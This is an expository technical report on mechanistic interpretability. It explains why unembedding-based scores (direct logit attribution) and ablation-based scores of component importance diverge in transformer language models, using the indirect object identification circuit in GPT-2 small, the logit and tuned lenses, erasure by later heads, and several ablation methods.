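# Why ablation-based and unembedding-based importance measures of network components diverge in language models

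## How a language model builds its prediction from components

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the components of a trained neural network that produce a given behaviour and to establish what each one does. To do this, they need to measure how much a component mattered to a particular prediction, and two scores are commonly used for language models. The unembedding-based score is calculated by converting a component's output into scores for the next word, and it measures how far that output favours the word the model predicted. The ablation-based score measures how much the prediction changes when the researcher removes the component and runs the model again. In trained models, the two scores often disagree about which components matter, even though one would expect them to agree at least roughly. They disagree because of how a language model builds its prediction.

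### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a good model puts a high probability on "Mary".

This report covers decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each position in the text can use earlier positions but not later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture in the form that much interpretability work uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard test subject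 and has 12 such layers.

Both kinds of layer compute something from the vector they receive and add the result to it, so the vector at any position is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. This sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a layer can affect later layers only by adding to it. Researchers call adding to the stream "writing" and computing from it "reading". Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this.

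An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run side by side. A head moves information from one position to another. At position *i* it forms a query vector from the stream there and compares it with a key vector from every position up to *i*. The closeness of each match determines an attention weight $a_{ij}$, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is then

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

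where $x_j$ is the stream at position *j*, as the head receives it, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The weights determine where the information comes from, and the two matrices determine what the head carries over and in what form. Standard code joins the heads' results together before a single matrix multiplication, but as Elhage and colleagues show, this is the same as letting each head add its own output to the stream. That is why one can treat a single head as a unit. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all.

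An MLP layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, applies a non-linear function to it, multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds the product to the stream. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the word "component" for anything that adds its output into the residual stream: an attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer, a single neuron. The levels nest, since an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs and an MLP layer's output the sum of its neurons' (apart from constant terms in some models). A researcher can pick whichever grain suits the question, provided no output enters the sum twice. If $c_0$ stands for the embedding and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the outputs of the components at the last position of the text,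 the final state of the stream there is simply

$$r = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_n$$

### From the residual stream to logits

Two further steps turn this sum into a prediction. The model normalises the vector $r$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_n)\, W_U$$

The result is one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to give probabilities.

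Normalisation keeps the size of the vector under control, and it comes in two common versions. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling and offset. RMSNorm, which later models such as Llama 2 use, omits the subtraction and the offset:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(r) = \frac{r}{\sigma(r)}\, G, \qquad \sigma(r) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{d} r_k^2}$$

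Here *d* is the length of the vector and *G* a diagonal matrix of learned gains. Everything in this formula is linear except the division by $\sigma(r)$, and so the logits break up into one term per component:

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(r)} \sum_{i=0}^{n} c_i\, G\, W_U$$

Ferrando and colleagues write the same decomposition without the normalisation. With normalisation, the terms still add up exactly on any given run, but the scale $\sigma(r)$ depends on the whole stream, so changing one component also slightly rescales the terms of all the others. Researchers commonly ignore this effect by fixing the scale at its value on the run they are examining. LayerNorm behaves much the same way, except that it adds a constant term that belongs to no component.

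Because of this decomposition, interpretability researchers say that a prediction accumulates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual description, that a transformer refines a representation in the residual stream step by step instead of computing its output all at once at the final layer.

A raw logit has no natural zero, however. Add 1 to every logit and the softmax returns the same probabilities as before, so a component that raises all logits equally has changed nothing, even though it has raised the logit of "Mary". There are two standard remedies. One is to centre the logits by subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary, as Rushing and Nanda do. The other is to take the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. Because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, that total cancels:

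$$\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}} = \log p_{\text{Mary}} - \log p_{\text{John}}$$

The logit difference also corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream, the "Mary" column of $W_U$ minus the "John" column (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025). A component's contribution to the difference is how far its output points along that direction, after allowing for the normalisation.

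Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to most other measures. It ignores components that favour both names equally, such as those that only make some name likely at this point in the sentence. It also treats equal contributions equally, which probabilities do not. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If the two names had equal logits before, Mary's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 88%. If Mary's logit was already 4 higher, her share rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. Measured by probability, the head's effect is 38 percentage points in the first case and less than 2 in the second, although it adds the same amount to the logit difference in both.

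One weakness of the logit difference, which Heimersheim and Nanda also point out, is that it can rise because the logit for "John" has fallen, even if the logit for "Mary" has not risen. Centred logits do not depend on the choice of a wrong answer, but unlike the logit difference, they do not screen out components that favour names in general.

### Two ways for a component to matter

Rushing and Nanda distinguish between components that raise the logit of the right answer directly, by writing towards it, and components that contribute only indirectly, by writing something to the residual stream that later components use. Position matters here because the model computes its prediction from the stream at the last position. A head or MLP layer acting at an earlier position writes to a different stream, so it can contribute only indirectly. Its output can reach the prediction only if at least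 one attention head carries it across, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Hydra Effect*.

At the last position, a component can affect the prediction through both routes. The sum above includes everything each component wrote there, but it does not show why the component wrote it. A late head's contribution may depend entirely on an early head whose own term in the sum is close to zero. Later components also do not respond in proportion to what they read, because attention weights and neurons are non-linear. For example, a small change in the stream can move a head's attention from one word to another.

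### The running example: indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the best-studied case of this kind. For *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences from 15 templates. Each sentence contains two names, one of which appears again as the giver of an object, and the correct next word is the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the correct and incorrect names, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

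*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the model's mistakes and reports an accuracy of about 80%. The two figures need not conflict, because a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the model assigned the correct name an average probability of 49%.

One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does something close to this with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. The positions in the table refer to the example sentence.

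| Group | Heads | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Write into the stream at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Give the same signal by another route, through what the previous-token heads wrote at "went" |
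| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name ("S" is for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and write towards "Mary" in the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | Attend to names in the same way but write against them |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | Normally contribute little; take over from the name movers when those are missing |

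The name movers directly raise the answer's logit by copying the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time. The negative name movers also write directly to the output, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

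The S-inhibition heads are the clearest case of the indirect route. They are in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero, and are not among the few heads with a large direct effect on the logit difference. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, then ran the rest of the model. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This happened because the name movers had shifted their attention to the wrong name. A score that measured only what the S-inhibition heads write towards the answer would miss nearly all of this effect.

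This account of the circuit is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 26 with its average, the remaining circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, which is good agreement. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. The account also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task when those after the first are removed. The circuit is still a good running example, because few other language model behaviours have been broken down by component in such detail. It also includes heads that become active when others are damaged, which Wang and colleagues noticed only after disabling the name movers.

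### The puzzle

McGrath and colleagues state that removing a component's output should lower the correct token's logit by at least the amount the component adds directly, but their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family contradicted this in most layers. The expectation rests on how later components use earlier outputs. Suppose a head at the last position adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and a researcher replaces its output with something that adds nothing to that logit. The direct loss is 0.5. Some later components may also have relied on the missing output, as the name movers rely on the S-inhibition heads, and would do their own work worse without it, so the total loss should be 0.5 or more.

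Rushing and Nanda illustrate the typical pattern with a head that directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2. Because the logit is a sum of component terms divided by a common scale, the 0.3 difference must arise because the terms of later components changed in favour of the correct token, the scale changed, or both.

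## Measuring importance by unembedding a component's output

Researchers usually call the unembedding-based score direct logit attribution. It is the part of a logit that comes directly from one component's output, and one run of the model is enough to calculate it for every component.

### Deriving the score

The score comes from the sum of component terms that makes up the logits, with the normalisation scale held at its recorded value, $\sigma^*$. The logit of a single token $v$ depends on only one column of the unembedding matrix, $w_v$. In a model with RMSNorm, multiplying this column by the gains gives a fixed vector, $u_v = G w_v$, with as many entries as the stream, and the logit is

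$$\ell_v = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{c_i \cdot u_v}{\sigma^*}$$

The term for component *i* is its direct logit attribution. This dot product is large when the component's output is long and points the same way as $u_v$, and negative when the output points away from $u_v$. Replacing $u_v$ with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ gives the score for the logit difference. For a centred logit, the vector is $u_v$ minus the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. LayerNorm also requires subtracting from each component's output the mean of its entries.

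For example, suppose the stream has only two entries, the gains in $G$ are all 1, and the embedding is zero, so the stream is the sum of three components' outputs. Let $u_{\text{Mary}} = (3, 1)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (1, 3)$. The outputs in the table add up to $r = (7, 1)$, so the scale is $\sqrt{(49 + 1)/2} = 5$.

| Component | Output | Share of "Mary" logit | Share of "John" logit | Share of difference |
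|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, −2) | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| B | (2, 2) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| C | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Component A accounts for most of the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", and C reduces that difference. B raises both logits by 1.6, so it contributes nothing to the difference. It seems only to make a name more likely at this point.

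The example also shows why the scale has to come from the full run. Normalising each output by its own size would make C's share of the difference −3.8, larger in magnitude than A's 3.5, and the shares would add up to −0.3 instead of the true difference of 2.4. McGrath and colleagues use the full run's scale because the model actually divided by it. They also show that the resulting score is a direct effect in the causal-inference sense.

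The same formula works at a finer grain. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so its score splits into one part per position:

$$\frac{h_i \cdot u_v}{\sigma^*} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\frac{(x_j W_V W_O) \cdot u_v}{\sigma^*}$$

This lets a researcher check how much of a name mover's contribution came from its attention to "Mary" and how much from other words. For a neuron with activation $m$ and output vector $o$, the score is $m\,(o \cdot u_v)/\sigma^*$. The dot product $o \cdot u_v$ depends only on the model's weights, so the text affects the score through $m$ and, more weakly, through the scale $\sigma^*$.

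### Streams, outputs and weights

Interpretability researchers multiply several things by the unembedding matrix, and the names for these procedures overlap. For example, McGrath and colleagues unembed a layer's output and call this the logit lens, a name that originally referred to a different procedure.

| Method | What goes into the unembedding | Needs a text? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
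| Logit lens | The whole stream as it stands after some layer | Yes | The prediction the model would make if later layers added nothing |
| Direct logit attribution | One component's output on one text, at the scale of the full run | Yes | That component's share of the final logits |
| Weight-only unembedding | A neuron's output vector or a head's weight matrices | No | The tokens the component favours when it is active |

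The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post applied the unembedding of the largest GPT-2 model to the stream after each of its 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, and the next ones gave rough guesses of the right kind of word. By the middle of the model, the eventual answer was usually among the top candidates. One exception was a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model needed to copy "plasma", but the lens did not show it as the top guess until the very last layers.

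The logit lens normalises each intermediate state by that state's own scale, so subtracting one layer's reading from the next does not give a component's score. If A, B and C act in that order in the example above, the lens gives a logit difference of 3.5 after A, 2.8 after B and 2.4 after C. B's direct logit attribution is zero, but the reading falls by 0.7 when B acts because B makes the stream's vector longer and the lens divides by a larger number.

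Weight-only unembedding doesn't require running the model. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by $W_U$ shows which tokens the neuron would promote and suppress. For a head, multiplying every token's embedding by $W_V W_O W_U$ gives a table of which tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, cite several papers from 2022 that interpret weight matrices in this general way. The results describe what a component can do and hold for every text, but they don't measure its importance on a particular text. A neuron whose output vector points strongly towards "Mary" adds nothing when its activation is zero. If its activation is slightly negative, which some common activation functions allow, it lowers the logit of "Mary".

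### Drift between layers and the tuned lens

An intermediate state need not make sense when unembedded. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 does but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return nonsense for it. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the existing state, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Training also usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

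These are tendencies, and Belrose and colleagues found that they hold much better in some models than in others. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_k$ is what layer *k* adds, the model's real output is

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(h_\ell + F_{\ell+1} + \dots + F_L)\, W_U$$

The logit lens sets every $F_k$ to zero. Later layers may add something far from zero on average, in which case the stream without their contribution is unlike anything the final normalisation and unembedding normally receive. The coordinates can also change gradually from layer to layer, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They measured it in Pythia 12B, an open research model, by computing which directions of the stream tend to vary together at each layer. They found that these patterns were less similar the further apart two layers were, even after they removed two outlier dimensions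 that dominated the comparison.

The effect on the lens can be large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's output. At most layers, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, in more than half the layers, the lens's top guess was often the word the model had just read.

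Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a correction before the unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained both to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This gave much better predictions from intermediate layers and far less bias. To check whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model, they searched for the directions in the stream whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed those directions from the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

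Scoring components with a tuned lens instead of the plain unembedding would not measure their direct effects, because the lens learns whatever helps it predict the final answer, including what later layers usually do next. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeats the objection that the lens relies on correlation and, on problems with unspoken intermediate steps, tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the concepts the model is using at that layer.

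Drift affects direct logit attribution differently. The dot product is exactly what the component's output adds to the logit, whatever coordinates the component uses, so an early head's score correctly measures its direct effect. But a score near zero is weak evidence that the head is unimportant, because the next layer may rely heavily on output that has almost no direct effect on the logit.

### How far to trust a reading at each depth

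Recent work also finds that readings from early layers are the least reliable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) compared the top-ranked tokens from the logit lens and the tuned lens. In early layers, the tuned lens mostly returned very common tokens, while the logit lens mostly returned tokens outside the thousand most common. Those less common tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary, so random guesses would mostly fall among them too. The paper concludes that the logit lens probably fails to decode early layers.

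Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to correct for drift without training a lens to predict the answer. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ would alter the final stream, at the same position and later ones. Averaging these estimates over a thousand texts gives a matrix $J_\ell$ that multiplies $h_\ell$ before the unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues report meaningful readings from layers where the logit lens gives none, though their readings from roughly the first third of the model are still noisy and largely uninterpretable. *U-Space* (2026), which uses a lens of this kind to study uncertainty, takes its readings at two-thirds of the model's depth because of that finding. A Jacobian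 lens includes part of the indirect route, since it accounts for how later layers respond to a change, but only on average and only for small changes. It does not measure what a component did on a particular text.

The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a layer-by-layer analysis of answers to yes-or-no questions with tuned lenses in place of the plain logit lens and found no sign of a significant effect. This check was exploratory and used 100 prompts and one training run per lens. It also scored a choice between a positive and a negative label, which is an easier test than identifying the top token from the whole vocabulary.

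Most of these comparisons concern the accumulated stream. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, also trained lenses for attention and MLP layers, which makes their results more relevant to scoring components. Depth mattered here too, and for lenses on the stream of GPT-2 small, the KL divergence from the model's prediction averaged 1.02 over the first four layers and was 0.04 at the last. Part of that gap would remain even with a perfect lens, because a layer that comes before most of the computation cannot contain the finished answer.

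Pettyjohn and colleagues then asked whether the places where a lens detects a behaviour are good places to change it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they ranked six kinds of activation by how many toxic words the lenses found in them, and again by how much the model's toxicity fell when they subtracted a "toxic" direction there. The rank correlation was −0.43. The lenses found the fewest toxic words in the outputs of MLP layers, yet changing those outputs reduced the model's toxicity most. With only six items, a correlation of this size could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that a strong lens reading identifies an important component.

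### When later heads erase what an early head wrote

Direct logit attribution splits the logits exactly into contributions from each component, but it measures a component's importance only under two assumptions. The first is that only the component's direct path to the logits matters. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI task violate this assumption because nearly all of their effect passes through the name mover heads. The second is that whatever a component writes into the residual stream remains there until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe a head that violates this assumption.

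They studied GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream of 512 entries. To track what becomes of a component's output *b*, they measured how much of it a later state of the stream *a* still contains:

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

This projection ratio is 1 if the full output remains and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. Across 300 samples of training text, the ratio for L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, both counted from zero) was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there until the end of layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 acted.

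Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. The heads might have written in that direction regardless of L0H2's output, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from what these heads carry over and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading what L0H2 had written. The researchers suggest that the model erases the output to free up space. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons and head outputs, and a signal that is no longer needed takes up room that later components could use. Elhage and colleagues had speculated about such "memory management" two years earlier.

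Erasure distorts the scores of every head involved. Janiak and colleagues took 30 samples of training text and, at every position, calculated direct logit attribution to the difference between the model's top two predictions, both for L0H2 and for the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on it. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70 and a fitted slope of −0.61, so when L0H2 appeared to add 1 to the logit difference, the erasing heads typically took away about 0.6. L0H2's large score and most of the opposing score come from a signal that was written early and then erased. Someone who read the scores separately would see a head that supports the prediction and a group of heads that oppose it.

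Erasure can also produce the gap between the two importance measures, even if no other head takes over L0H2's function. Removing L0H2 leaves the erasing heads with none of its output to erase, so their negative contribution disappears too. By the figures above, if L0H2 had a direct score of 1, removing it would cause a loss of only about 0.4.

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which the score would mislead. They found four tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with L0H2's usual output and, for each token, wrote a prompt that it would naturally complete. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave L0H2 a score favouring "bottom" over "top". The researchers then replaced the head's input with the input it would have received on unrelated text, using 300 samples, and its score barely changed.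 The same swap greatly changed the scores of the other heads that had ranked highest on each prompt. L0H2 pushed towards "bottom" whatever its input, so it could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard to choose the answer.

This evidence comes from one head in one small model, on prompts chosen to expose it. It doesn't show how common such heads are in larger models, although McGrath and colleagues saw signs of something similar in late MLP layers. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging the score over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out. They also recommend combining the score with interventions on the model.

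### Extending the accounting to links between components

The other assumption, that only the direct path counts, is easier to relax. Direct logit attribution works because, once the normalisation scale is fixed, a logit is a dot product between the residual stream and a fixed vector. Many other computations in the model also begin with a dot product. For example, a neuron takes the dot product of the normalised stream and its input vector, then applies a non-linear function. One can therefore divide the input to that function among the earlier components in the same way as a logit.

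In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this principle to build diagrams of a computation, called attribution graphs. The units in these graphs are "features" rather than heads or neurons. The features come from a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. It has a large stock of features, but only a few are active on any text. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tendency to output a certain word.

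For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder and the real MLP layers, so that the substitute model gives exactly the original output. They then freeze the normalisation scales, as in direct logit attribution, and also the attention patterns. With both fixed, the link from an active feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

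where $a_s$ is the activation of *s*, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from the output of *s* to the input of *t*, including paths through the frozen attention heads. The total input to *t*, before its activation function, is the sum of its incoming links. Logits work the same way, and an indirect contribution becomes a chain of direct links. When the model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group" and has already written the N, the graph links the feature for "Digital" to one for saying D in the right place, and this in turn to a feature for saying "DAG". The open-source package *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for other models.

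Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head carried from one position to another but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt", but the graph only links the earlier "Sally" to the answer. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph should have the same gap on the IOI task, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

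On unusual prompts, the error terms can account for almost everything, and the graph doesn't show where they come from. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when what mattered was that something switched them off. Its links are exact only for the model's state on that prompt. To test whether they predict what happens when that state changes, Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the real model and compared the results with the graph. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

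## Measuring importance by ablating a component

The ablation-based score compares the model's predictions on a text before and after a researcher replaces one component's output. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes the effects of any resulting changes in later components. It also depends on the replacement the researcher chooses.

### Defining the score

Let $y(x)$ be the chosen output on text $x$, for example the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Let $y(x \mid c_i \leftarrow a)$ be the same output when the researcher sets the output of component *i* to some vector $a$ and lets every later component recompute. The ablation score is

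$$A_i(x, a) = y(x) - y(x \mid c_i \leftarrow a)$$

A positive score means that the component was helping. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a helpful component gets a negative score in their formula.

Here $c_i$ is the component's output at the last position of the text. Some studies replace a component's output at every position, so their scores include effects from earlier positions, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

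### What to put in the component's place

Setting a component's output to zero is the simplest option, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for most models. The exception is a model trained with dropout, which sets random outputs to zero during training so that later components learn to work without them. Most other methods derive the replacement from the component's outputs on other texts.

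| Method | Replacement | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | The effect of everything the component writes, including any part that never varies |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a set of texts | The effect of how its output here differs from its usual output |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another text, drawn at random from the set | The effect of swapping in output meant for an unrelated text |
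| Matched counterfactual | Its output on a copy of this text with a few key words changed | The effect of the information those words carry |
| Optimal ablation | The one constant vector that does the least damage on average | The damage that remains when the component carries no information about the text |

The matched counterfactual is a form of activation patching, and some researchers use that name for resample ablation as well.

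*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component's output can harm the prediction. Deletion removes information that later components needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the text as a different one or puts the model in a state that no training text produced. In the paper's example, a model must tell two inputs apart and relies entirely on one component to do so. If the component's information were removed, the model's best prediction would be a probability of 50% for each answer, for a loss of about 0.69. Swapping in the component's output from the other input would make the model give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss would be infinite.

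All of these methods carry some risk of spoofing. Later components may never have received a zero vector from the ablated component, and zeroing an output usually changes the normalisation scale too. They may never have received the mean output either. Suppose a head writes a vector $v$ when the answer is the first name in the sentence and $-v$ when it is the second, and the two cases are equally common. Its mean output is zero, which it never writes. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, but that it can be arbitrarily bad otherwise.

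Resample ablation only uses outputs that the component actually produces, but these can contradict what the other components have written. This is a problem in the IOI task, where two sentences from different templates may differ at almost every position. Li and Janson also tested GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, where the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. These sentences all come from one template, and resample ablation did much less damage.

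Matched counterfactuals reduce the conflict by keeping most of the text the same. For IOI, Li and Janson changed only the names, and for Greater-Than they changed the last two digits of the first year to "01", which makes every two-digit ending from 02 up a valid answer. But someone has to design the change for each task, and some texts have no good match. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so a replacement at a given position would come from a different word.

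*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives direct evidence that some interventions put a model in abnormal states. Zhang and Nanda did the reverse of ablation, corrupting a prompt and then restoring one component's original output at a time. They corrupted IOI sentences either by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" or by adding large random noise to that word's embedding. On normal sentences, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After the word swap, they behaved as they normally would on a sentence in which the names had exchanged roles. After the noise, they divided their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

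Ablation cannot avoid unusual states altogether. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value is nearly always predictable from the other neurons in its layer, so almost any replacement creates a combination that the model would never produce. In their view, this matters only if later components respond differently to the replacement than they would to the real value.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They replace the component's output with the constant $a^*$ that minimises the average loss:

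$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid c_i \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's original prediction, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence between $M(x)$ and the prediction after ablation. $a^*$ has no formula, so it is approximated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Replacing the component's output with $a^*$, the constant that gives the smallest expected loss, can't give a higher expected loss than zero, mean or resample ablation. Those three use replacements that don't depend on the current text, so the expected loss of each is an average of the losses from one or more constants, which can't be lower than the loss from $a^*$. This argument does not cover matched counterfactuals, which depend on the text and may still carry useful information about it.

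The difference is large in practice. Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The last column of the table compares each ranking of the components with the ranking under matched counterfactuals.

| Method | Mean loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with matched counterfactuals |
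|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

The optimal constant carries no more information about the text than zero or the mean does, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss from zero and mean ablation to spoofing. If they are right, most of what zero ablation measured for a typical component here was damage caused by the replacement itself.

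Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain and that the fitted constant may trigger mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks. The second possibility matters for studies of compensation because a search for the least harmful constant would favour one that makes a backup head take over, if such a constant exists. The score also cannot show whether a component was helping or hurting, because KL divergence is never negative.

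### How the reference value alone can create a gap

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the same token on every text, no later component reads its output, and the normalisation scale stays fixed. Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of 3. Zero ablation removes the 3, so it gives the same score. Mean ablation replaces the head's contribution with its average, which is also 3, so it gives a score of 0. Direct logit attribution and mean ablation therefore differ even though no other component has compensated for the ablation.

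The general relation follows from the formula for the direct score. Let $u$ be the unembedding direction for the chosen logit or logit difference and $\sigma^*$ the scale on the original run. Then

$$A_i(x, a) = \frac{(c_i - a)\cdot u}{\sigma^*} + R_i(x, a)$$

The fraction is the change in the component's direct effect, and $R_i$ is everything else, namely the responses of later components and the change in scale. Subtracting the ablation score from the direct logit attribution gives

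$$\frac{c_i \cdot u}{\sigma^*} - A_i(x, a) = \frac{a \cdot u}{\sigma^*} - R_i(x, a)$$

The first term on the right is the direct logit attribution of the replacement, which is zero under zero ablation but can be large under any other method.

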